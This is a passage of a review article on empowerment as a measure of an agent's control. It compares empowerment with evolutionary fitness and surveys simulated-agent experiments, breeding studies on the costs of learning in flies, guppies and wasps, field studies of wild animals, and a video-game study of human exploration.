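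The simplest case shows why. The program keeps a change only if the loss doesn't rise. A small change raises the loss only if it points uphill, so the program rejects about half of the changes. Those it accepts point downhill on average, and their movements in all other directions cancel out. If each parameter changes by a typical amount σ, an accepted change moves the network about 0.8σ downhill. But a network with a million parameters also moves about 1,000σ in directions that make no difference to the loss, so this method may need far more steps than gradient descent.

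The proof covers a single network whose changes a program accepts or rejects by a fixed rule. A living population differs in several ways that affect whether selection reduces anything like a loss.

### Where the analogy fails

**Drift.** The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out. In a finite population, a rare type can disappear by chance even if it is the fittest. By J. B. S. Haldane's approximation, a single new mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. Neural network training is also noisy, but the program can calculate the same downhill direction again at the next step, whereas a population that loses a useful mutation has to wait for it to arise again.

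**Competitors.** A type's fitness often depends on which other types are common. Suppose a forest has short and tall trees, and the tall ones take their neighbours' light. If a fraction s of the trees are short, a short tree leaves 1 + 3s seedlings and a tall one leaves 2 + 3s. Tall trees always leave more seedlings than short ones, so they take over. But as they spread from 10 per cent of the forest to all of it, the average number of seedlings per tree falls from 3.8 to 2. Selection lowers mean fitness at every step, whereas gradient descent with small enough steps never makes its own objective worse.

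This dependence also breaks the match with Bayes' rule, where the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe the others. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) concludes that the replicator equation is more general than Bayes' rule. Harper proves that a quantity like a loss can still exist. If a population has a mix of types that rare mutants can't invade, and that mix contains every type, the KL divergence from that mix to the current one falls whenever the population is close enough to it. But some populations have no such mix. If three types beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, their shares can cycle forever without reducing any such quantity.

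Sexual reproduction splits up successful combinations of genes through recombination. Suppose that organisms with genes A and B leave 3 offspring, those with neither leave 2, and those with only one leave 1. If an organism with both genes mates with one that has neither, and the genes are inherited independently, each of the four possible combinations will appear in a quarter of the young. The parents have an average fitness of 2.5, but their young average only 1.75. In the Price equation, this loss appears in the term for differences between parents and offspring. Neither Bayes' rule nor gradient descent has a step that exchanges half the parts of two good solutions.

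**Changing environments.** Suppose the climate dries after a hundred years, so that only 30 per cent of years are wet. The lineage that divides its seeds 70/30 in favour of wet years now grows by 0.63 bits a year, while the half-and-half lineage still grows by 1 bit. The half-and-half lineage would catch up in about 32 years. Training data can change too, but a designer usually fixes them, or at least knows when they change. Shalizi's theorems don't apply if a type's past performance doesn't help predict its future performance.

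**Choice.** A designer chooses a loss because a low value should mean that the system does what the designer wants. If it doesn't, the designer can choose a better loss. Nobody chose fitness, so it can't be a bad choice in that sense. Rivoire and Leibler make a similar distinction between investment and biology. An investor decides what to maximise, but a population's growth rate matters whatever anyone wants, because faster-growing lineages come to outnumber slower ones. A low loss is therefore evidence of success at a task someone set, while high fitness is evidence only of success at leaving descendants.

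### What this implies for empowerment

The fitness value of information depends on what organisms sense, while empowerment depends on how much their actions can influence the environment. In Rivoire and Leibler's model, organisms don't affect their environment. The plants therefore have zero empowerment over the weather, whether their lineage grows by 1 bit a year or by 2.

The plants do have some control over whether they survive, which can be measured as empowerment by treating the choice of form as the action and survival or death as the outcome. Without a cue, a wet-year seed survives with probability 0.7 and a dry-year seed with probability 0.3, so the empowerment is 0.119 bits. A perfect cue raises it to 1 bit. This increase of 0.881 bits is exactly the amount by which the cue raised the growth rate.

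This match depends on there being only two kinds of year. With three equally likely kinds, a perfect cue raises the growth rate by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but it raises empowerment by only 1 bit, because there are still only two outcomes, survival and death. The match also holds only for the effect of the cue. If matched plants left 8 offspring instead of 4, the growth rate would rise by 1 bit and empowerment would stay the same.

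The law of requisite variety, an older theorem from the early years of cybernetics, connects information with control by limiting how well a regulator can cancel out disturbances. As Rivoire and Leibler state it, the value of information for control can't exceed the mutual information between a disturbance and its measurement. They add that populations whose members each take their own readings can exceed this limit. But control here means keeping something constant, whereas empowerment depends on being able to make it vary. An animal that always keeps its body at 37 degrees regulates its temperature perfectly, but you can't tell from its temperature which of several possible actions it chose.

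None of these theorems connects empowerment with fitness in general, but one modest link is easy to prove. Suppose an organism gains one more ability without using any extra resources, and can still do everything it could do before. Neither its empowerment nor the highest growth rate its lineage could achieve can fall, because both are maximums over all ways of acting, and the organism now has more of them. This is the counterpart of the result that information never does harm if acquiring it takes no resources.

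This result is weak because empowerment and fitness need not increase together. A new ability to flip useless switches increases an organism's empowerment but not its number of offspring. A tree that gains the ability to release its seeds in stronger winds may leave more offspring, but its empowerment doesn't rise if it never senses where the seeds land. The argument also assumes that the organism makes the best use of its options and that its rivals don't respond to those options.

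### The argument from survival

Researchers who expect a stronger link usually base their argument on how death affects empowerment. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) point out that a dead agent ends up in the same state whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero. They infer that more empowerment should, on average, mean a better chance of avoiding death. Daniel Polani, who helped to introduce empowerment in 2005, co-wrote the paper.

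The first step follows from the definition, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent can be close to death while its empowerment is far from zero. For example, an agent might have to choose between two rooms. In one, it can move to any of 8 places, all safe. In the other, it can move to any of 16, but has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, whatever it does. Its one-step empowerment is 3 bits in the safe room and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 bits in the dangerous one. If it maximised one-step empowerment, it would choose the dangerous room, where its chance of surviving ten steps is about 35 per cent.

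A longer horizon can make the agent choose the safe room. If the agent takes three steps to reach any place in either room, the dangerous room is worth only 0.729 × 4 = 2.9 bits, less than the safe room. But if the dangerous room has 32 places, it is worth 3.6 bits again, and the agent chooses it. Empowerment penalises the risk of death, but enough extra options can outweigh the penalty. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that short and long horizons lead to different behaviour.

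Social insects show that survival is also not the same as fitness. A worker honeybee flies long distances, finds flowers and helps to build and defend the hive, but she usually has no offspring. The queen rarely leaves the hive and can lay more than a thousand eggs a day. The worker probably has more empowerment than the queen, because she has more ways to affect what she senses. Inclusive fitness counts the worker's help to relatives, but empowerment has no corresponding rule for the control that an organism gives to others.

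A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin. This reduces her empowerment to zero, but selection can still favour stinging if it saves enough of the colony. It may be reasonable to treat the colony as the agent and say that the sting preserves its options. But the definition of empowerment doesn't specify which group counts as the agent, so someone has to decide.

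Parasites are a harder case, because they reproduce for themselves. Adult tapeworms have no gut and absorb food through their skin. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives in crabs, swims freely as a larva, but the adult female has no limbs and grows through her host like roots. Both descend from animals with more organs for sensing and acting. Inside a host, animals that used less energy to grow and maintain such organs may have left more offspring. Salge and colleagues' evolutionary hypothesis, that adaptation raises the empowerment of organisms, is therefore false as a universal rule.

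*Sacculina* changes the behaviour of the crab, which then cares for the parasite's brood as if the brood were its own. This large influence over another animal counts towards the parasite's empowerment only if the parasite could vary it and sense the different results, which an adult with few sense organs probably can't do.

The 2005 hypothesis also applies only if everything else is equal, and an organism with an organ does not bear the same burdens as one without it. Parasites are therefore not a counterexample. But this condition also means that the hypothesis can't be used to predict anything about an organ until someone has measured the burden it imposes, and almost every organ imposes some burden.

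Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, make a weaker claim that fits these cases better. They treat a drive towards empowerment as a proximate cause of behaviour, the mechanism at work in the animal, and inclusive fitness as the ultimate cause, the reason that selection kept the mechanism. Such a drive needs to help only on average, in the conditions where it evolved, and may reliably do harm in others. Animals with a given body may usually do better by keeping their options open even though the tapeworm's ancestors lost their guts, because the claim concerns how an animal uses the body it has. The evidence for it therefore has to come from behaviour.

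## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

Experiments with artificial agents have tested empowerment as a motive, by having agents pursue it, and as a substitute for fitness, by breeding agents for it. Researchers could also test it as a measure of ability by checking whether agents with more empowerment perform better. Most experiments test it as a motive, and very few test it as a measure of ability. Success in one role is weak evidence of success in another. For example, even if a robot balances a pole by seeking empowerment, robots that balance better may not have more empowerment.

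### Breeding sensors and limbs

In their 2005 companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for an agent on an infinite grid. A source at the centre emits a signal that weakens with the square of the distance. The agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor consists of up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body, and the reading is which detector picks up the strongest signal.

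The breeding program starts with five random layouts. In each generation, each of the five layouts produces five mutants, which gain or lose detectors, and the program keeps the best five of the parents and mutants. A layout's score is the agent's four-step empowerment minus 0.001 for each detector. The researchers ran the program at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each time.

For an agent that started at the source or ten cells east of it, the best sensors gave 4.32 bits. This is log₂ 20, so the agent could bring about any of the 20 readings. For an agent that started 20 cells east and 20 cells north, the best sensor gave only 2.81 bits, equivalent to control over seven readings. Near the source the detectors formed a cluster, from which the agent could tell roughly where it was, while further out they formed an arc, from which it could tell only the direction of the source. When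 Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 at distances from 1 to 20 cells, the best layout switched from cluster to arc at about 12 cells. The population already contained arcs at shorter distances, but they scored lower there than clusters did.

The 2005 paper also reports the reverse experiment, in which the agent had a fixed sensor with 16 readings and the program evolved its set of possible jumps. Near the source, four jumps were enough to reach the maximum empowerment of 4 bits. At three places further out, the program kept only two or three jumps, which gave 2.81 bits. Repeated runs produced very different sets of jumps with the same empowerment, whereas the sensors evolved for distant places were almost identical each time. Klyubin and colleagues expect selection on real limbs to be stricter, because moving them takes energy.

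These experiments use empowerment as a stand-in for fitness. They show that small mutations can increase empowerment step by step, and that the resulting bodies suit the environments they were evolved for. The winners' high empowerment is expected, since the program selected for it. Because nothing in the simulation eats or dies, the experiments can't show whether empowerment correlates with reproductive success.

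The 2005 paper contains an example where selection for empowerment and natural selection could differ. If sensing uses resources, an animal that lives in total darkness should lose its eyes, and selection for empowerment would remove them. But if the animal can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment would preserve the flash and the eyes, even if the flash is useless. Natural selection would preserve them only if they helped the animal leave more young.

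### A memory for a robot dog

The 2008 paper includes an experiment with a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog. The dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds. An infra-red sensor in the head then measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. In a run of 1,000 tilts, the researchers repeatedly put a book in front of the dog for 100 tilts and then took it away. The book changes how a tilt affects the reading, so knowing whether the book is there gives the dog more control over the reading.

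The dog had no sensor for detecting the book, so Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to develop a one-bit memory for it. After each tilt, a rule updated the bit from its old value, the tilt and the sensor reading. The algorithm favoured rules whose bit would most increase the dog's empowerment if the dog knew its value. The researchers repeated this for 196 ways of rounding the angles and distances.

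| What the dog knows | Empowerment in bits, across the different roundings |
|---|---|
| nothing about its situation | 0.52 to 2.03 |
| the bred memory bit | 0.56 to 2.15 |
| whether the book is there | 0.61 to 2.15 |

When knowing the book made a clear difference, the bred memory usually provided nearly all of that difference. The memory bit had come to track the book, although the program used only data from inside the robot.

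Here too, empowerment was a criterion for breeding and not the dog's motive, since the dog moved its head at random throughout. The researchers had also made the book the only outside thing that affected the dog's control. In a busier room, one bit might have tracked some other change that affected the readings more, whether or not that change was important for the dog.

### Balancing

The best-known experiment in the 2008 paper tests empowerment as a motive. A cart on a track carries a metre-long pole on a hinge. The agent pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons for 0.06 seconds at a time. It senses only the angle of the pole, sorted into 101 bins. The horizon is ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, which allows 1,024 different sequences.

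If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when it is upright. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment drops abruptly to zero, because the pole falls whatever the agent does. Empowerment is slightly higher than in the upright state, by 0.07 bits, in some states where the pole leans to one side but is already swinging back. The agent can't reach these states through its own pushes, so they don't affect its behaviour.

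The controller used a model of the cart to calculate the ten-step empowerment that would follow each of the two possible pushes, then chose the push that led to higher empowerment. It kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that goal and it never looked more than 11 pushes ahead. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that drives to keep some bodily variable steady might arise in a similar way.

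But the simulation makes a fall irreversible. When the pole reaches the horizontal, the program sets its speed to zero, and under the equations of motion pushing the cart then has no effect on the pole's angle. An agent can therefore retain control only by keeping the pole up. Klyubin and colleagues point out that their controller would fail if the task were to drop the pole to the right. They reply that an agent can easily drop an upright pole later but can't raise a fallen one. This supports empowerment as a way to prepare for an unknown task, which is a weaker claim than saying it solves the task.

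Later work, including a 2011 paper by Jung, Polani and Stone, extended the method to other continuous systems. *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, reports that agents that pursue only empowerment balance a pendulum, a bicycle and a marine vehicle upright. These tasks are much like the cart task. An upright bicycle can go almost anywhere, including onto its side, whereas a fallen one can do very little. These results are good evidence that empowerment finds positions with many options without a hand-written reward, but they show little about how it performs when the valuable state offers few options.

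### The price of a goal

Klyubin and colleagues argue that a long enough horizon would make an empowered agent pursue goals too. Hunting uses up a predator's energy and temporarily reduces its empowerment, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and so gives it more control later. However, empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons, and in a small world a long horizon can make every place look equally good. Catenacci Volpi and Polani instead put the goal directly into the calculation, which lets them measure how much control an agent gives up by pursuing a goal and how much return it loses by keeping control.

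Return is the total reward an agent collects. In most of their grid worlds each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal, so lost return amounts to extra steps. Goal-directed empowerment is the channel capacity over only those mixes of action sequences that have a high enough expected return:

$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h;S_{t+h}\mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A^h)] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

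Here $a^h$ is a sequence of h actions, and Q is the agent's expected return if it carries out that sequence from state s and then takes the best route to the goal. The minimum acceptable return is $\bar{Q}_s$. A modified Blahut-Arimoto algorithm solves the problem. It multiplies the probability of each sequence by an extra factor that grows with the sequence's return, and a parameter μ sets how strongly it favors sequences with higher returns.

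In a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a move goes sideways one time in five. With a horizon of two steps and no concern for the goal, the average empowerment is 1.93 bits. An agent that uses the mix of actions that achieves this empowerment for two steps, and then heads for the goal, takes on average 1.78 steps more than necessary. At μ = 128 the agent takes the best route from every cell, but its goal-directed empowerment is zero in most cells because only one two-step sequence is good enough. The expert who always takes the best action had no effective empowerment for the same reason. The exceptions are four cells with about 0.4 bits, where several sequences are good enough.

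At intermediate settings, the agent may stop before it reaches the goal. In one world, the shortest route leads through a narrow tunnel, where the agent has few options. With a horizon of four steps and μ = 0.03, it stops at the entrance. At 0.04 it goes one cell in, and at 0.17 it passes through to the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the hesitation to caution and suggest that it could be useful if the goal might change.

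One experiment used a larger world and a horizon of three steps. The agent that gave some weight to empowerment went around a tunnel, while the agent that maximized only return went through it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random place. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent that weighed empowerment did no worse than the other after the goal moved, and may have done slightly better. This is a small benefit, considering how well the test suited empowerment. The goal moved in every trial, so the results don't cover cases where it stays put and the detour is wasted.

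In another experiment, the agent could choose between two goals. The route to one led through a cell with an extra half-point penalty, and the route to the other led through cells where the agent often slipped. With a high μ the agent took the slippery route, and with a lower μ it took the penalty to keep control. In both cases it first moved up the middle of the grid, which kept both goals within reach for as long as possible.

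All of these agents have a perfect map and learn nothing. In the experiments, empowerment is a motive that competes with a task, and the results show that even in simple worlds, an agent keeps less control the more strictly it pursues a goal.

### Worlds where losing control means dying

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared empowerment with two other motives in a five-by-five grid world with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent loses one unit of energy per step, gains 15 from a meal and can store at most 30. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can see whether a source is full only when it stands there. An agent with no energy left cannot move.

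One of the rival motives is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. The other comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks observations that reduce its uncertainty and avoids states that conflict with its built-in preferences. Here the agent preferred to avoid running out of energy. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources and explored more when it had more energy. The active inference agent and the empowered agent, which had a horizon of five steps, each stayed mostly near one source.

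The food sources are eight steps apart, so the empowered agent could not take the distant one into account. A horizon of ten steps would have included it, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote thought this would take too much computation. The other two methods had no such cut-off, because they discount the future gradually. The empowered agent may therefore have stayed near one source because of its short horizon rather than the motive itself.

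An empowered agent in this world also seeks food partly because food gives it something to control. An agent with more than a few units of energy can't starve within five steps, so the threat of death doesn't affect its five-step empowerment. But its observation includes its energy level. Far from food, it will have exactly five fewer units after five steps, whatever it does. Near food, it can choose whether to eat, so its actions also affect its energy reading.

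The rule that a starved agent can't move ties survival to control by design. A hibernating animal, by contrast, survives by temporarily giving up control. Suppose the agent could survive an energy shortage only by sleeping for 20 steps, during which it could do nothing. With a horizon of five steps, its empowerment would be zero as soon as it fell asleep, but above zero while it was awake and had energy left. An agent that always moved to the state with more empowerment would therefore stay awake and starve.

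In robot navigation, collisions have the same effect as starvation. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, propose a measure for machines that move without randomness through continuous space, where ordinary empowerment is infinite. They use the logarithm of the volume that a robot can reach in a fixed time without hitting anything. For the fixed time, they suggest how long the robot needs to stop from full speed. They multiply the usual reward for approaching the target by this measure, after scaling the volume by a constant c. A smaller c makes the robot more careful.

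They trained a simulated drone to get past an obstacle and tested it on 100 maps with gaps of different widths.

| Reward in training | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| approach to the target only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| with empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| with empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| with empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

On 100 maps, the difference between 82 and 89 per cent could easily be chance, but the difference between 82 and 99 is much too large to be. The drone with c = 1 also spent over 72 per cent less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle. Here empowerment was a motive added to a task, and it made the drone safer but somewhat slower. But the measure counts only paths without collisions, so it is by definition close to a measure of safety. The drone without the empowerment reward learned to avoid obstacles only because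 a crash ended the episode. Daubt and Redder did not compare their reward with other methods for safe navigation, so a simple penalty for flying close to walls might have worked as well.

### Groups of empowered agents

When several agents share a world, one agent's control can interfere with another's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future sensor and the other agents' actions as noise. The program adjusts the agents' action probabilities in turn until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own probabilities. Each agent then acts to increase either its own empowerment or another agent's.

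The smallest group is a pair of pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent turns its own hinge, senses its own angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. When both pursue their own empowerment and one is much stronger, the stronger agent tends to hold itself upright and use the tendon to restrain the other. When their strengths are similar, both can stand up together, but each usually has less empowerment than a dominant agent. If one agent instead works to increase the other's empowerment, the other can often stand up even when it is too weak to do so alone.

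The larger experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed. Each tends to turn towards its neighbours' average heading, but can also steer. Without steering, the whole flock soon flies in one direction, and average empowerment falls because each agent has less influence over its own heading. When each agent steers to increase its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams that move in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher. In a variant with one leader and 99 other agents, the others steer to increase the leader's empowerment. They line up with one another, and the leader moves against their direction of travel.

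Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent tries to maximise the number of different views it could have in the future. Those agents stay together and fly in the same direction. The two objectives are closely related, but one depends on what an agent sees around it and the other on its own heading. The choice of sensor can therefore determine whether agents that keep their options open form one flock or two opposing streams. This makes it harder to use such models to explain real flocks, unless there is independent evidence of which futures a bird can distinguish.

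These agents can't die and have no task, so the experiments test empowerment only as a motive. They also show that when one agent gains empowerment, another can lose it, which an experiment with a single agent can't show.

### Competence

The doctoral thesis *Empowerment as a Task-Agnostic Measure of Domain Competence* (Edge, 2021) treats empowerment as a measure of competence, a role the other experiments leave out. It starts from the problem that it is hard to measure and predict how competent a person or a learning machine can become in a given field. For example, employers don't know in advance who will be good at which job, and engineers don't know which problems a type of machine-learning system can solve.

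Potential empowerment doesn't depend on the policy, so it is better suited to forecasting the limit of what an agent could learn to do than to measuring its present skill. A cart with a stronger motor, or a sensor that distinguishes more angles, may have more empowerment, and a learner might eventually do more with that cart.

To test this, researchers would have to calculate empowerment for many different bodies or learning systems, train each on the same range of tasks, and check whether those with more empowerment scored better. They would have to choose the tasks independently of empowerment and include some that reward giving up control, such as dropping the pole to the right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used random environments to compare places, not agents, and studies of language models in text games compare agents by effective empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues did vary the body in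 the right way when they evolved sensors and limbs in 2005, but they never gave the agents a task.

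## Studies of animals and people

The simulated agents had no offspring except those a program bred for them, so whether ability and fitness rise together has to be studied in living things. Biologists have bred animals for better learning or larger brains and then measured how well they survive and reproduce. They have also tested wild animals and tracked which lived longest. Psychologists have begun to test whether people seek empowerment.

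### Flies bred for learning

Animals of the same species differ in how well they learn, and part of this difference is inherited. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, take this as a hint that better learning ability also reduces fitness in some way. If better learning always raised fitness, selection should already have removed most of the inherited variation.

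They tested the idea on fruit flies from their own earlier experiment. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), they gave flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one flavoured with orange and one with pineapple, and made one bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour between generations so that an inherited dislike of one fruit wouldn't help. After 51 generations, the flies learned faster and remembered better than unselected flies.

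Mery and Kawecki then made larvae compete for scarce food. Larvae from the lines bred for learning consistently did worse than those from the control lines. Crossing the selected lines with one another did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding was not the cause. The larvae had no use for their learning ability in this contest, which suggests that the ability puts flies at a disadvantage even when they don't use it.

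The same learning ability therefore raised fitness in one environment and lowered it in another. Good learners left more offspring in the breeding experiment because the experimenters had designed it to favor them, but their descendants were at a disadvantage among hungry larvae.

Learning also trades off with lifespan. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than those of controls. Flies bred for long life over many generations learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared when flies were bred for either trait, it is less likely to be an accident of one set of fly lines.

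Selection can also favour learning without anyone intending it. Male fruit flies normally fight off rivals and court females on rotting fruit. Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced flies into monogamy, and after a few dozen generations the males were worse at learning (The New York Times, 2014). Competition for mates had apparently maintained their ability to learn. The decline could mean that this ability lowers fitness when it isn't needed, or only that harmful mutations built up once learning no longer mattered.

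Survival and reproduction don't always go together either. *The quick are the dead* (2018), a study of pheasants, cites an experiment on roundworms in which males bred to learn smells better had lower survival but sired more offspring. A biologist who recorded only survival would have concluded that better learning lowered their fitness.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues bred guppies for brain size instead of learning, using a method described in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015). They couldn't weigh a live guppy's brain, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents. They started with three stocks of 75 pairs each. From each stock, they bred one line from the offspring of the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest brains for their body length,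 and another from the offspring of the 20 per cent with the smallest. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in brain size by 9 per cent.

Large-brained females did better in a test of learning about numbers. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed brain size affects learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended the conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later tests have given mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) tested 96 females on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found no link between brain size and learning.

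The large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially the males, and the females had 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. This fits the hypothesis that brains and guts, which both use a lot of energy, compete for it. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that hypothesis, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work in mammals.

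In the 2015 study, the researchers put 800 adult guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, an estimated 50.2 per cent of large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 per cent of small-brained ones. Among males, the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are more colourful, and so easier for a predator to see. The fish had almost as much food as they could eat, so the experiment was a poor test of how much of a disadvantage a large brain is when food is short.

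The survival advantage reversed without predators. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept guppies from the same lines in benign conditions, where large-brained fish of both sexes had lifespans 22 per cent shorter than small-brained ones. Whether a larger brain raises a female guppy's fitness therefore probably depends on how dangerous her stream is. Combining the numbers above can't settle this, because the survival advantage grows with each week of exposure to predators, while the shortfall in offspring is for a single brood.

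### Wasps with little sign of a cost

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, looked for similar costs in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They used four lines bred to associate a colour with a host, and four control lines. Over ten generations of selection, the share of wasps that chose the right colour a day after training had risen from about 62 to 67 per cent.

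The fast learners matched the controls in body fat, size, and number of eggs and offspring. Their memories also faded no faster over five days. Their estimated death rate was 22 per cent higher than that of the controls, but the difference could have been due to chance, as the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher. The experiment therefore can't exclude a loss of lifespan as large as the one in flies.

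One result did suggest that fast learning reduces fitness. The researchers stopped selecting some of the lines after the tenth generation and kept selecting others every six or seven generations. By generation 32, the lines without selection had lost some but not all of their advantage over the controls. Fast learning would have had no particular reason to decline if it did not reduce fitness. Because the decline was slow, Liefting and colleagues infer that the reduction is small. They suggest that the main disadvantages may occur outside the laboratory, where a wasp might lose time to learning or act on a lesson that turns out to be wrong.

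### Wild animals

Breeding experiments can establish that a change in ability causes a change in fitness, but the animals live in conditions that researchers choose. In field studies, researchers test wild animals, or test animals and then release them, and record how long they live or how many young they raise. These studies measure fitness in natural conditions but are weaker evidence of cause.

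*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that followed this order, most of them in the field. The studies covered 26 species and reported 211 relationships between a test score and a measure of fitness.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant relationship | 149 | 71% |
| Better performers had higher fitness | 48 | 23% |
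| Better performers had lower fitness | 14 | 7% |

If ability had nothing to do with fitness, about 11 of the 211 results would be significant by chance at the usual statistical threshold, half of them in each direction. The 48 positive results are many more than chance would produce, provided that researchers publish their failures as readily as their successes. However, Madden and colleagues found that larger studies were less likely to report an effect, as one would expect if small studies are published mainly when they find one. Of the 62 significant relationships, 43 were restricted, for instance to one sex or to animals of a certain weight, and none of the analyses had been registered in advance.

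Ability may still affect fitness when a study finds no significant effect. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (2025) points out that most such studies last only two or three years and that tests of cognition are noisy. Selection may also act mainly through rare events, such as an extreme winter, that a short study misses. In social species, poor learners can follow a few skilled companions, which reduces the differences in fitness.

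Studies found relationships with survival more often than with reproduction. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Madden and colleagues estimate that a test of survival has a 43 per cent chance of finding an effect, compared with 9 per cent for a test of reproduction. But no study in the review counted an animal's offspring over its whole life. The best measures counted the young that reached independence in one season, which is a poor measure of lifetime reproduction for a bird that breeds for ten years.

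Even where cognitive performance is linked to survival, the direction of the link differs between species. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice on attention, problem-solving, learning and self-restraint. Mice that did better on problem-solving and self-restraint survived longer, and surviving males were better at reversal learning, in which an animal has to give up a learned association when the reward moves. A combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival. *The quick are the dead* found the opposite for reversal learning in pheasants, with slower learners surviving longer in the wild.

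Members of the same species can also do well in different ways. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 grey mouse lemurs, small primates from Madagascar, and recorded which ones they later recaptured. Lemurs with better cognitive scores lived longer, but so did heavier and more exploratory lemurs, and the more exploratory ones tended to have worse cognitive scores. Some lemurs seem to benefit from gathering accurate information, while others benefit from covering more ground.

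### Intelligence and family size in people

*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (2016) summarises evidence that people who score higher on general intelligence tests tend to do better at school and work, be healthier and live longer, but don't necessarily have more children who go on to reproduce.

Genetic studies mostly use schooling as a proxy for intelligence because it is easier to record. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with long education had children later and had slightly fewer. Among people born between 1910 and 1990, the average genetic score fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Years of schooling also depend on personality, family and the education available in a country, so the study didn't measure selection on intelligence itself. The effect was small, and the study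 covered one society in one century, when contraception was spreading and women were staying in education longer.

### Empowerment in a video game

The best-known test of whether people seek empowerment uses an online game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Players can reuse every element they have as often as they like. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about one in 75) produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million combinations tried by 29,493 players.

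An element's empowerment score is the number of different elements it can help make. "Human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1, so combining life with clay, which makes a human, is more empowering than combining life with space, which makes an alien. This score simplifies the original measure. It omits the logarithm, rates a single element rather than a player's whole collection, and counts combinations with elements that the player doesn't own yet.

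Players can't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers estimated what a player might guess. They described each element by a list of numbers derived from how its name is used in Wikipedia. One neural network learned to predict from these lists whether a combination would work, and another what it would make. The researchers trained both networks on some of the game's real combinations and used only their predictions for the rest. A combination's estimated empowerment is its predicted chance of success multiplied by the number of further elements the result is expected to lead to.

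The rival explanation was uncertainty-guided exploration, in which players try whatever they have used least. For each choice, Brändle and colleagues compared the combination the player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, and measured how well the empowerment and uncertainty scores each distinguished between the two. A model with both scores described the players' choices best, and empowerment had the larger effect.

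Paid volunteers then played two smaller versions of the game. Tiny Alchemy kept the ordinary names and pictures. Tiny Pixels had the same rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names.

| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Average combinations tried | 158 | 466 | 159 |
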